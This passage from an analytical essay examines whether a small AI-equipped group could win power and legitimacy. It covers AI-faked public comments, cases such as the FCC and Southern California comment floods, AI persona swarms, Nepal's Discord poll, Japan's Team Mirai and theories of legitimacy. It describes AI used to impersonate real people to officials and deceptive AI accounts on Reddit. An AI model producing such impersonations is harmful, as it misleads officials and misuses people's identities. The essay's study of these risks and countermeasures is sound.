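Researchers could test this question more directly by adapting the experiment by Walker and colleagues, in which a forged memo made students less likely to challenge an unfair arrangement. They could place participants in groups under a new committee with no power to punish anyone. An AI would argue to some groups that the committee should make their decisions, other groups would elect the committee, and the rest would neither hear from the AI nor vote. The committee would then order everyone to give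 up part of their payment, and repeat the order some months later. Each time, the researchers would record who complied and what each person expected the others to do. If the groups that had only talked to the AI obeyed as readily as those that had voted, both times, this would be strong evidence that persuasion can substitute for a procedure such as an election.

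## Can AI fake the public support that officials count?

A group that can't persuade 10,000 people to write to a regulator could have an AI system write the letters and sign them with other people's names. Officials rarely know the people who write to them, so they may count 10,000 letters as 10,000 supporters. If this works, the group could win official backing without changing anyone's mind. It might also gain some validity, because people who hear about the letters may conclude that others accept the group.

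### What a letter tells an official

Officials often have to decide questions that most people have never thought about. A letter shows them that a real person holds a view and cares enough to write. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, argue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that because writing takes effort, mail has long been a strong signal of how much an issue matters to people.

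Suppose a letter takes an hour to write and only one opponent in 50 bothers. Forty letters then suggest 2,000 opponents. If a website reduces the work to one click and half the opponents use it, 40 letters suggest 80 opponents. If software invented the senders, officials can't use the letters to estimate how many opponents there are.

AI can remove the effort of writing to officials even when the senders are real. Objector, a British service, scans planning applications and drafts objections to them in minutes. Its founders estimated that they spent hundreds of hours on the planning process opposing one building conversion near their home, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). A council that receives 40 such objections can still count 40 neighbours, but it learns much less about how strongly they feel.

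Public comments are easy to fake partly because they aren't votes. An agency invites them to learn of facts and arguments it has missed, so it has had little reason to check who sent them. Election officials have a much better reason to compare each name on a party's petition with the electoral register, because the number of signatures determines whether the party reaches the ballot. The twelve would therefore find it easier to fake many comments than to fake the signatures needed for a place on the ballot.

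### Emails to 7,200 legislators

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether American state legislators would treat machine-written emails like human ones. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, on these letters and had it write more. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators.

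Legislators replied to 17.3% of the students' emails and 15.4% of GPT-3's. With this many emails, the gap is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. The reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care, and GPT-3 did slightly, though not significantly, better on education. On the other three issues, its rate was about four percentage points lower. GPT-3 made some obvious mistakes. One email introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Current models would make far fewer such mistakes.

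A reply is weak evidence of influence. A legislator's assistant may have sent a standard acknowledgement, and a legislator can answer politely and then vote the other way. The experiment didn't measure votes, and each legislator received only four or five emails. The students' letters didn't come from genuine local constituents either, so legislators were already willing to answer letters that a person had made up. AI mainly makes such letters easier to produce.

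Replying can also expose a fake. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails that supported a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about them, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

### Eighteen million fake comments

People could fake public support by the million before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments on the proposal. New York's Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021).

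A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to WNKY's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. The group had hired marketing companies to recruit real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes entries, but nearly all of these companies made up the responses, according to the Attorney General's report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021). The companies attached the names and details of real people who hadn't agreed to take part, as Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* explains.

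Fake comments were also submitted in favour of net neutrality. One college student in California, using an automated script, apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that New York's Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies took part in the fraud or knew of it directly. Her office obtained $4.4 million in penalties and repaid profits after investigating three marketing companies, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

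Investigators could easily see that something was wrong because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, as Kreps and Kriner point out in their Brookings article. AI can now word every comment differently, which would remove that clue, but people could still notice that somebody had used their names.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman already supported repeal. But they buried the roughly four million comments that the Attorney General didn't classify as fake, which would have made it hard for anyone at the FCC to learn what the public thought.

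### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and encouraged manufacturers to sell more electric ones. The board usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules and rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

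The emails came through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that the firm had contacted more than half a million people. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded, which is plausible if they only had to click a button. The volume alone therefore doesn't show that the emails were fake.

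The district's staff had other reasons to be suspicious. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Takemura reports that several messages with different names came from the same CiviClick address, although a platform might also send genuine messages that way. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and only five answered. Two confirmed sending a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it.

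Three out of five is 60%, but with so few answers the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the five were typical. They may not have been, because people who never wrote to the agency might be more likely to reply, out of alarm, or less likely, if they took its message for spam. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten. The district said it couldn't draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

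No one has proven that AI wrote any of the emails, either. After the newspaper's story appeared, Clevinger said that CiviClick hadn't used AI to write letters in this campaign, though it offers the tool and uses it in others. He declined to explain how the firm had produced the comments or found the people, citing confidentiality agreements. Supporters of the rules doubt his denial, and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* describes the comments as AI-generated without mentioning that he denied it.

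Nobody has shown that the emails changed a vote. People inside the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said they made a "massive difference", but he has a commercial interest in saying so. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result. However, Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* describes other pressures that could have led members to vote no even without the emails. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Klink also listed almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups as opponents.

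There is better evidence of misused names from a smaller campaign near San Francisco. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that sent at least 85 letters about a rule against gas water heaters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they hadn't written the letters attributed to them. The group denied using AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Staff at the local air district recommended delaying the rule by a year, though there is no proof that the letters were the reason. Where officials usually hear from only a few people, a campaign may need fewer than 20,000 letters to look like a public outcry.

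### Investigations and a new law

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura covered the case. On 1 April, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) was still calling for one.

The legislature acted sooner. It passed Senate Bill 1159 with no opposing votes in either house's final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" under the state's laws on public meetings, public records and rule-making. People may still use AI to help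 with their own letters, as long as they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would.

The ban covers only fakes made with AI. If Clevinger is telling the truth, the ban would not have applied to CiviClick's campaign, and a similar federal law would have missed the broadband industry's 8.5 million invented comments. Older laws against fraud or identity theft might cover such cases. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own. CiviClick supports the law and says its platform already complies.

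### Simulated crowds

AI personas that talk to one another in public could imitate a whole community, whereas faked letters only imitate separate people. In 2025 Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that coordinated personas could adapt to people's reactions and make a view look widely shared. They were forecasting and did not show that anyone had swayed a public this way.

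Researchers have demonstrated parts of how AI could fake public support. In 2025, Orlando and colleagues built a simulated social network in which some AI agents were assigned to promote a message. Agents that knew only which other agents shared their goal coordinated almost as well as agents that planned together. But the audience was also simulated, so the study couldn't measure effects on people.

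Researchers at the University of Zurich did test AI accounts on real people. The accounts argued under invented identities on the Reddit forum Change My View for months, and the researchers didn't tell its users until 2025. This showed that invented people can take part in a real discussion, but the accounts didn't stage agreement with one another. Neither study tested whether a simulated crowd could convince people that their neighbours had accepted a new authority. That would be difficult in a small town, where a shopkeeper who reads 500 messages praising the committee can ask her customers whether they wrote any of them.

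### Checking who is real

The most direct response is to check identities. The Southern California district is considering a system that would verify that a human submitted each comment. A simple version might ask for a postcode, but software can easily invent a plausible one. Asking for an official document would work better but deter more people. California's open-meeting law lets people comment without giving their name or address, which matters to a tenant who wants to complain about a powerful landlord. Two civil liberties groups opposed Senate Bill 1159 partly because officials might have to question people to confirm they were human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

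Software that detects AI writing avoids those questions but makes mistakes. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time and an agency receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them machine-written. The detector will correctly flag 90 of those, but it will also flag 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half the flagged comments will be genuine. It would also miss a fake that a person typed, and might flag a comment from a real resident who used AI to improve her grammar. The new law lets agencies use the detection tools that AI companies must provide. The committee describes these tools as checking audio, images and video, so they may be little use against a plain email.

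Officials could instead take random samples. The Southern California check would have been informative if more people had answered; 100 replies would have given a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. An agency could survey 1,000 residents chosen at random, with a margin of about three points, and no campaign could change the result just by sending more emails. But surveys cost money, and a simple count of answers gives someone who has never thought about water heaters the same weight as someone whose business depends on them.

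In-person hearings bring back some of the effort that AI removes, because people have to give up an evening to attend. That effort also excludes many people who work nights, have young children or have disabilities. The planner Kelly Hickler points out in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that online comments let agencies hear from these people.

If officials do none of this, they may trust all comments less. Suppose a council receives 500 genuine letters but assumes that 80% are fake. It will count them as 100, so 400 people will have written for nothing. A politician who dislikes what the letters say could also use the possibility of fraud as an excuse to ignore them. In Southern California, at least two of the senders were real, and thousands more may have been. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff,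 Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) sets out to study how generative AI affects political attitudes, communication and behaviour beyond the direct effect of the messages. This research may eventually show how large the problem is.

If AI can fake public support, honest new groups would lose the most, as honest new firms do when any firm can have a polished website. A nurses' union can show a council that it has 3,000 members who pay dues every month, but the 300 real supporters of a new twelve-person group would have to give their names and addresses or come to a hearing to show that they exist.

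## How have small, digitally organised groups won real office?

In Nepal and Japan, efforts that began with a few organisers and cheap software have put people in office. Tens of thousands of protesters were in Nepal's streets in September 2025, so they did not have to prove that they existed. Within days, several thousand people on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, chose a former chief justice as interim prime minister, and the president appointed her. In Japan, a party founded by an AI engineer in May 2025 held 11 seats in the lower house nine months later.

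### Five days in Nepal

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not registered under its new rules. Many young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children showing off their wealth online, and they had little faith in the established parties. Mulmi (2025), in *From Streets to Discord*, counts 27 prime ministers since 1990.

Hami Nepal, a small charity, opened a Discord server late on 7 September to coordinate a protest the next morning. About two hours later the server had 217 people online, according to Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State*. The organisers printed a code linking to the server on their banners, so that news photographs would advertise it, and asked 140 social media personalities to share it.

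On 8 September police fired on protesters near parliament, and 19 people died. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, the main government complex and the Supreme Court. According to *How the two days of Nepal’s September protests were planned on Discord* (Dudraj and Pokharel, 2025), the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned at around 2 p.m., about 40 hours after the first message on the Discord server. The army then took over security and imposed a curfew.

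The street protests had removed the government before anyone voted online for a replacement. The army chief met representatives of the protesters and asked who should lead the country, and they took his question back to the server.

### Who voted on Discord?

By then the server had about 160,000 members, but far fewer took part in the decision. More than 10,000 people joined the debate and about 6,000 others watched on YouTube, according to Al Jazeera's *‘More egalitarian’* (2025). One participant told BOOM, an Indian news site, that 30,000 to 35,000 were listening. In the last of several polls the organisers held that week, Sushila Karki received 3,833 of 7,713 votes (49.7%), just short of the majority that Green European Journal reports.

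About one vote was cast on Discord for every 2,450 of Nepal's nearly 19 million registered voters. Some of those votes probably came from abroad, since Tech Policy Press' *Nepal’s Gen Z Used TikTok and Discord to Win a Historic Election* describes members in many countries. About half of Nepal's population had no internet access. Participants used pseudonyms and nobody checked their identities, so one person could vote from several accounts, and anyone controlling 4,000 accounts could have outvoted all of Karki's supporters.

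The organisers also had a lot of influence over the choice. Many participants wanted Balendra Shah, a rapper who was mayor of Kathmandu, but the moderators said they could not reach him, and he was not on the final list of five. The Nation (2025) asks who had the authority to ban accounts, and on what grounds. It also reports complaints that Sudan Gurung, Hami Nepal's founder, controlled access to the talks with the army.

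### From a poll to a prime minister

President Ram Chandra Paudel swore Karki in on 12 September, dissolved the lower house and called an election for March. Under the constitution, a prime minister should come from the lower house, and Karki wasn't a member. Gagan Thapa, a leader of the Nepali Congress party, called the process unconstitutional. Gupta raises a similar concern in *The Birth of Modern Democracy at a Constitutional Cost*. But the president normally appoints prime ministers, so officials had a familiar reason to obey Karki and to expect their colleagues to do the same.

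The people on the server seem to have understood that they could only recommend someone. Shaswot Lamichhane, the 18-year-old who helped run it, described the exercise as a way to gauge people's preferences. In another poll, according to Brown Political Review's *A Discord-Led Democracy*, 89% of nearly 7,000 voters wanted to petition formally for Karki's appointment, a request that someone else would have to grant.

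Karki might have been chosen even without the poll. As a judge she had helped jail a serving minister for corruption, and in 2017 the government tried and failed to impeach her. She had joined the protest outside parliament on 9 September, and Shah endorsed her. Nobody outside the talks knows whom the army and the president would have picked on their own.

Even so, the poll probably made Karki much easier to agree on. The protesters had no recognised leader, and any name the generals proposed would have looked like the army's candidate. The debate ran live on YouTube and local television, so protesters, officers and politicians could all see the result and know that the others had seen it. Lamichhane thinks this helped legitimise Karki, because people could explain why she in particular had the job.

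She also asked for less than most rulers do, promising to hand over power within six months. She left office on 27 March 2026, two weeks late. Officials who doubted her could put up with her until the election, but would have had much more reason to resist someone who planned to stay.

### What the election settled

Nepal elected a new lower house on 5 March 2026. Turnout was 59%, with 11,168,032 of 18,903,689 registered voters taking part, according to Online Khabar's *जनताले छानेका २७५ प्रतिनिधि* (2026). That is about 1,450 times the number of votes in the Discord poll. More than 800,000 people had newly registered, and over two-thirds of them belonged to Gen Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal’s general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026).

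Shah's party, the Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP), won 182 of the 275 seats, 125 in constituencies and 57 from party lists, according to Prothom Alo's *Nepal's RSP party of Balendra Shah wins majority* (2026). Sharma's *After Landslide Election Victory, Former Rapper Balendra Shah All Set To Become* (2026) describes this as the largest majority in more than six decades. Shah had only recently joined the party, which had existed since 2022 and had come fourth that year, according to Ada Derana's *Rapper-politician Balendra Shahs party wins Nepal election* (2026).

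Oli stood again and lost his own seat to Shah, and his party acknowledged its defeat, according to Bianet's *Nepal* (2026). *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana, 2026) reports that Shah's government had Oli taken into custody the day after Shah took office. The election therefore settled who governed Nepal, and the losers accepted the result, but it couldn't settle whether Karki's appointment had been lawful, because she wasn't a candidate.

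The Discord users' favourite in September won the national election in March, which suggests that they had judged the public mood fairly well despite being so unrepresentative. But nobody could have known this before the election from 7,713 anonymous votes.

### The same organisers fail

Almost immediately after Karki's appointment, a faction led by Gurung demanded that she leave office too, because it disliked her choice of ministers. "If we come back to the streets, no one can stop us," The Nation quotes him as saying. Karki stayed in office, even though Gurung had the same platform and followers as a week earlier and was much more famous.

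The comparison is useful because the organisers' tools had changed so little, while Nepal now had a prime minister, an election date and quieter streets. To remove Karki, the army and the president would have had to reverse their own decision from days before. However, nobody counted Gurung's supporters, and most people on the server may have wanted to keep Karki, whom they had just chosen. He may therefore have failed as much because he had too few supporters as because her position was strong.

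Monarchists did no better. A participant told Al Jazeera that a pro-monarchy Discord group was running at the same time, but it didn't get a nominee into office. The main royalist party won five seats in March. The group's size is also unknown, so this is weaker evidence, though it shows that having a server was not enough to win office.

Gurung eventually got into government by a more ordinary route. He joined the RSP, won a seat in parliament and became Shah's home minister.

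### Team Mirai

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, first ran for office in Tokyo's 2024 election for governor. On a YouTube livestream, an AI avatar answered voters' questions about his policies. He won 154,638 votes, about 2.3% of the total, and came fifth.

He founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025. The party let people discuss its draft manifesto with a chatbot, which turned their comments into proposed changes that the party could accept or reject. The party later built a website that uses AI to explain parliamentary bills in plain Japanese. The twelve could copy all of this, and it would let them answer far more people than a small party normally can.

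The table shows how the votes turned into seats.

| Election | Votes | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo governor, 2024 (Anno alone) | 154,638 | 2.3% | Fifth place |
| Upper house party lists, July 2025 | 1,517,890 | 2.6% | 1 of 50 seats |
| Lower house party lists, February 2026 | 3,813,749 | 6.7% | 11 of 176 seats |
| Lower house constituencies, February 2026 | 156,853 | 0.3% | 0 of 289 seats |

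The first two rows show how much the electoral rules mattered. Anno got nothing with 2.3% of the vote in a contest for one post, but 2.6% in a national list vote gave him a seat in parliament. That 2.6% also put the party above the 2% threshold for public funding, which it used to set up a team of engineers. All 11 of its seats in 2026 came from party lists (Jiji Press, *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)*, 2026). If Japan had elected the whole lower house from single-member constituencies, the party would probably have won no seats.

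Team Mirai also lost two seats because of the rules. It won enough votes for two seats in the Kinki region, around Osaka, but had dropped its top candidate there after learning that he had worked for a company whose executives were later arrested over accounting fraud. The two remaining candidates were also standing in constituencies, where neither won the 10% of the vote needed to qualify for a list seat. Both seats went to rival parties, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling party cedes 14 Lower House seats to other parties*.

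### AI, a famous founder or unhappy voters?

It's hard to say how many votes the party owed to AI. Its vote share nearly tripled between 2024 and 2026, but it had used AI from the start, so AI alone can't explain the growth. Better tools may have helped, but the party also had a seat in parliament, public money and eight months of news coverage, which may have helped too and which Anno didn't have in 2024. Most of the 3.8 million people who voted for the party in 2026 had presumably never suggested a change to its manifesto.

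AI could still have won votes indirectly. A party that promises to modernise government looks more credible if it has already built something that works, and journalists had a reason to write about it. If so, later parties that offer a chatbot would gain much less, because part of the benefit came from novelty.

Anno's reputation must also have helped, since voters had heard of him and his technical background fitted his message. But a well-known founder does not guarantee seats. Shinji Ishimaru came second in the same Tokyo election with about 1.7 million votes, more than ten times Anno's total, after a campaign that relied heavily on online video, yet his party, Path to Rebirth, won no seats in 2025.

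Team Mirai's gains may also have had little to do with the party itself. Brookings' *Japan's thunderbolt election* interprets them, along with those of the nationalist party Sanseito, as a sign that some voters were frustrated with the established parties. Sanseito, which was not known for AI, went from 2 seats to 15. The largest opposition group fell from 172 seats to 49, so many voters were looking for another party.

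### Did the formal steps merely ratify the result?

In both countries a small group did the organising, with support from far more people. One could argue that cheap digital organisation was the decisive change, and that presidents and election officials only confirmed what had already happened. Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord* comes close to this view when it describes Nepal's army and president as accepting the online result as a legitimate way out of the crisis.

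Nepal's history supports part of this argument. Mass protests also forced the country's rulers to give way in 1990 and 2006, long before Discord, but political parties led those protests and had leaders ready to take over. In 2025 the protesters rejected the parties, so they needed another way to agree on a nominee. The Discord server let them do so within days and at almost no cost. Without it, the generals might have chosen somebody themselves or kept control for longer.

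But digital organisation was not enough by itself, or Gurung should have had a much better chance of replacing Karki. The poll counted for so much because the office was vacant, the country was in chaos and the army needed an answer to a question it had asked. No poll could have put Karki in charge of the ministries, as her appointment did, or dissolved parliament, as the president's order did. The dissolution led to an election in which 11 million people took part.

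The argument works less well for Japan. Anno's software did not get him into office in 2024, although his share of the vote was almost the same as the share that put him in parliament a year later. Election officials also did more than confirm the party's support when they gave two of its seats to its rivals.

A group of twelve could plan for Team Mirai's route much more easily than for Nepal's. They could look for a legislature that fills some seats from party lists, and they would know in advance roughly how many votes they needed. Repeating what happened in Nepal would depend on a crowd bringing down a government and the army then asking the group who should lead next.

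## Does legitimacy constrain power or follow successful control?

Nepal's officials obeyed Sushila Karki after the president appointed her, while Afghans pay taxes to the Taliban, whom nobody appointed. Political theorists disagree about why people obey in such cases. Some think rulers can do only what enough people believe they are entitled to do. Others think people obey whoever is securely in control, and accept that ruler's right to rule later or not at all. If the second group is right, twelve people with good AI systems could take power first and seek legitimacy afterwards.

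### Why the few depend on the many

In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising how easily a few people govern many. The many are stronger, so he concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this applied even to tyrants. A Roman emperor could drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he needed the good opinion of his own guards.

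Hume accepted that fear and self-interest also make people obey, but he didn't think a ruler could start with them. One man can hit only the people within his reach, so anyone else who fears him must expect others to carry out his orders. Likewise, promised rewards are worth something only if people expect the ruler to be able to deliver them. The twelve could win over some individuals with cash in advance, but a promised job in their future government would be worth very little.

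Hume thought wealth alone would not be enough either. If a group owned much of a country but had no part in governing it, he argued, the public would stay attached to the old government. But a group with even a small constitutional share of power could gradually enlarge that share, as England's House of Commons had. By that reasoning, Team Mirai's 11 seats are a better start toward political power than Medvi's hundreds of millions of dollars.

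Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, explains how opinion turns into taxes and soldiers. Margaret Levi, an American political scientist, calls compliance quasi-voluntary when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. A government earns this confidence by keeping its promises, deciding fairly and showing that it will catch people who don't pay. But Levi thinks a trustworthy government is legitimate only if people also accept the reasons why it holds power. She expects people to behave in three ways:

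- Someone who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion.
- Someone who thinks it trustworthy complies if it will make other people comply too.
- Someone who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate complies without needing either.

Willing taxpayers save a government a lot of money. Suppose a town has 1,000 shops that each owe 100, and it costs the council 60 to make each reluctant shopkeeper pay. If 900 pay willingly, the council spends 6,000 collecting from the rest and keeps 94,000. If nobody pays willingly, it spends 60,000 and keeps 40,000. An unpopular council can still govern this town, but with less than half the money.

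The difference can matter even more in a crisis, when a government needs more from people than its enforcers can extract. Levi studied why men volunteered for twentieth-century wars. English-speaking Canadians enlisted in high numbers, but French speakers resisted. They thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, and that the constitution allowed it to consider conscription only if Canada was invaded.

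Both groups lived under the same government, so its control of the country can't by itself explain the difference. But French speakers also had a practical reason to stay home, since officers might give orders in a language they didn't understand. The evidence on taxes is weaker. Levi and colleagues used African survey data to link trustworthy government with people's willingness to pay tax, but had no data on who actually paid.

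### Obedience without belief

A disliked government can last for decades if its opponents have nothing to join. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* (1986), Przeworski argued that regimes survive when there is no organised alternative. He thought a loss of legitimacy would bring a regime down only if people inside the ruling group also broke with it openly.

Przeworski recalls an episode from communist Poland that fits this. In 1965 the authorities let voters at rural meetings replace the official candidates for the lowest level of local council. An analysis that Przeworski helped write found that the replacements were party members at almost the same rate as the people they replaced. There was no sign of a movement against the regime. Yet the party's leaders, who had sometimes tolerated spontaneous protests, could not tolerate even this much uncertainty. Unlike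 a protest, which eventually ends, a working election gives people a regular way to choose somebody else.

Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, recommends that social scientists stop using legitimacy to explain obedience, because the word covers several different mechanisms. In a 2012 blog post of the same title about an earlier draft, he argues that stability explains legitimacy more than the reverse. He admits that "the limited relevance of legitimacy" might have been a better title, since appeals to legitimacy can matter when people are fairly free to leave or object.

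That exception covers many of the people a newcomer has to deal with. A hospital can choose another payroll supplier and an engineer can turn down a job, so their opinion of the twelve directly affects what they do. Marquez's argument is much more relevant to governments than to companies, because a shopkeeper can't choose another tax office.

Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes obedience without belief in Syria under Hafez al-Assad. Official propaganda made claims such as that Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist", and Syrians behaved as if they revered him. Wedeen argued that the regime benefited even though people found these claims absurd, because seeing everyone repeat them showed people how much the regime could make them do. The drawback for a ruler is that he can't tell loyal subjects from frightened ones.

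The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people hiding what they want because of social or political pressure. Kuran (1989) uses the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Suppose ten people dislike a government, and each will protest once enough others are protesting. One needs nobody else, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine. The first person protests alone and nobody joins. If one of the two who needed two others now needs only one, she joins, and the rest follow one at a time until all ten are protesting.

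In this example, a tiny change in one person's mind brings down a government that looked safe the day before. Kuran argues in *Now out of Never*, his article on the revolutions of 1989, that east Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding their dislike of communist rule. Lenin made a similar mistake about Russia. Kuran told Persuasion, an online magazine, that weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see one.

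Private opinion matters in Kuran's theory, even though sceptics can use his work to show that people obey governments they despise. People who sincerely support a government have no hidden wish for change to reveal, so few of the ten people in his example would have joined a protest against a ruler they liked, however many others were protesting.

### Do people come to approve of what they can't escape?

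Successful control might also change what people sincerely believe. In *On stability and legitimacy* (2012), Marquez suggests that people usually find reasons to approve of a system once they think it will last. He discusses Maya, a cleaner in Delhi and a Dalit, the group at the bottom of India's caste system. Her father-in-law had paid another Dalit $20 for the "rights" to clean ten houses, and no other cleaner dared to take them from her. The work marked her as polluted, but it paid $100 a month, and she defended it to her son, who wanted her to stop. When the city sent vans to collect the rubbish, her business started to look doomed, and she wept over what she had lost because of caste.

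Maya had good practical reasons for defending the arrangement, so her story doesn't show that she ever thought it just. Psychologists who study system justification, the tendency to defend existing arrangements, have looked for such a change in belief. In one experiment by Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons, people read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Compared with another group, people supported the change more if they thought it was certain and less if they thought it might still fail. In another study, by Laurin, Kay and Steven Shepherd, Canadians who read that leaving the country would become harder were more inclined to attribute a pay gap between men and women to real differences between the sexes.

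These results suggest that the prospect of being ruled by the twelve should make people angrier while getting rid of them still seems possible. Once the twelve seem permanent, some people should start to find merits in them. But the experiments measured opinions about speed limits and pay over a very short time, and a usurper asks people to accept much more than a lower speed limit.

History also suggests that people don't always come to accept a government's authority, even after decades. French-speaking Canadians had lived under the federal government for almost fifty years when the First World War began, and many still rejected conscription. Communist parties ruled eastern Europe for about forty years and, if Kuran is right, failed to win over much of the public.

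### When control and legitimacy separate

The views make different predictions about a ruler who has only control or only legitimacy. The last column of the table covers a middle position, that legitimacy matters mostly because it affects whom people expect others to obey.

| Situation | If legitimacy limits power | If belief follows control | If expectations matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler has control but little legitimacy | Enforcement costs stay high and the ruler is weak in a crisis | Approval grows as the ruler seems more permanent | The ruler is safe until people see others deserting |
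| A claimant has legitimacy but no control | Many people keep helping the claimant, even at a cost | Support fades as hope of a return fades | Support depends on whether people expect a return |
| A regime falls | Opinion has turned against it | An organised alternative has appeared | A public event has changed what people expect |

A long reign is weak evidence of legitimacy by itself. The Taliban's rising tax revenue could come from belief in their right to rule, coercion or the lack of anyone else to pay. Guaidó's fading support fits the second column, but also the third, because people had less and less reason to expect him to govern.

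The timing of a collapse is more informative. Eastern Europe's governments looked solid and then fell within months of one another, which fits the expectations view better. If opinion alone brought regimes down, these governments should have weakened visibly as people turned against them. But the difference in enlistment between English- and French-speaking Canadians is easier to explain if legitimacy limits power.

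We would learn more by privately asking the same people what they thought of a new ruler before the takeover, soon afterwards and several years later, and recording whether they paid their taxes. Few rulers would allow this, and frightened people might still lie. In *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022), Przeworski warns that support for any regime is difficult to assess and complains that theorists ignore how authoritarian rulers provide things people value. Some obedience that sceptics attribute to fear or resignation may therefore be sincere.

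Rulers can also combine several ways of staying in power. Gerschewski's *Three Pillars of Stability* lists legitimation, repression and co-optation, which means giving important people a stake in the regime. A ruler with little legitimacy might therefore survive by spending more on police and favours. This is compatible with Levi's view if she means that a lack of legitimacy makes power more expensive to keep, but not if she means that an illegitimate ruler has to fall.

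The definition of legitimacy can also make the disagreement disappear. Eyal (2025) argues that the legitimacy of a law and people's compliance with it are one question, and that a theory of legitimacy should explain what makes compliance more likely. This encourages researchers to study practical mechanisms. But if everything that increases compliance counts as legitimacy, so does a policeman's threat, and we can no longer ask whether a ruler can do without legitimacy.

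### Expecting other people to obey

Hume anticipated the middle position when he wrote that a tyrant's power beyond his own physical reach depends on our opinion or on the "presumed opinion of others". A guard who despises the tyrant may still obey him if he thinks the other guards will obey.

*Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* contains a model of the same situation among a regime's insiders. Suppose a move against the regime needs *k* people to succeed. An insider who moves with fewer than *k* − 1 others can expect punishment, but one who stays loyal while *k* or more others move ends up on the losing side. Neither choice is safe, so insiders look for signs of what the others will do. Their problem is much like the coordination game army officers face during a coup.

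Przeworski thinks the founder's approaching death, an economic crisis or foreign pressure can serve as such a sign. A loss of legitimacy can too, but only if people show it through unrest or mass disobedience. If a thousand officials privately stop believing in the regime, none of them learns anything about the other 999. Insiders may therefore change sides very quickly even though their interests haven't changed.

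The experiment with the forged memo gives this position some support, since apparent approval from others was enough to discourage students from challenging a system they disliked. It also explains why rulers work so hard to control what people can say in public. As Marquez points out, a regime whose claims were obviously true would have less need to police public discussion.

But if each of the ten officials in a town will obey the twelve only after another does, none of them will. One official has to go first, either because she thinks the twelve are entitled to command or because they have paid or threatened her. Others then have to hear about it and believe that more will follow. An old government can rely on habit to create that expectation, and a newly elected one can rely on a rule that everybody knows.

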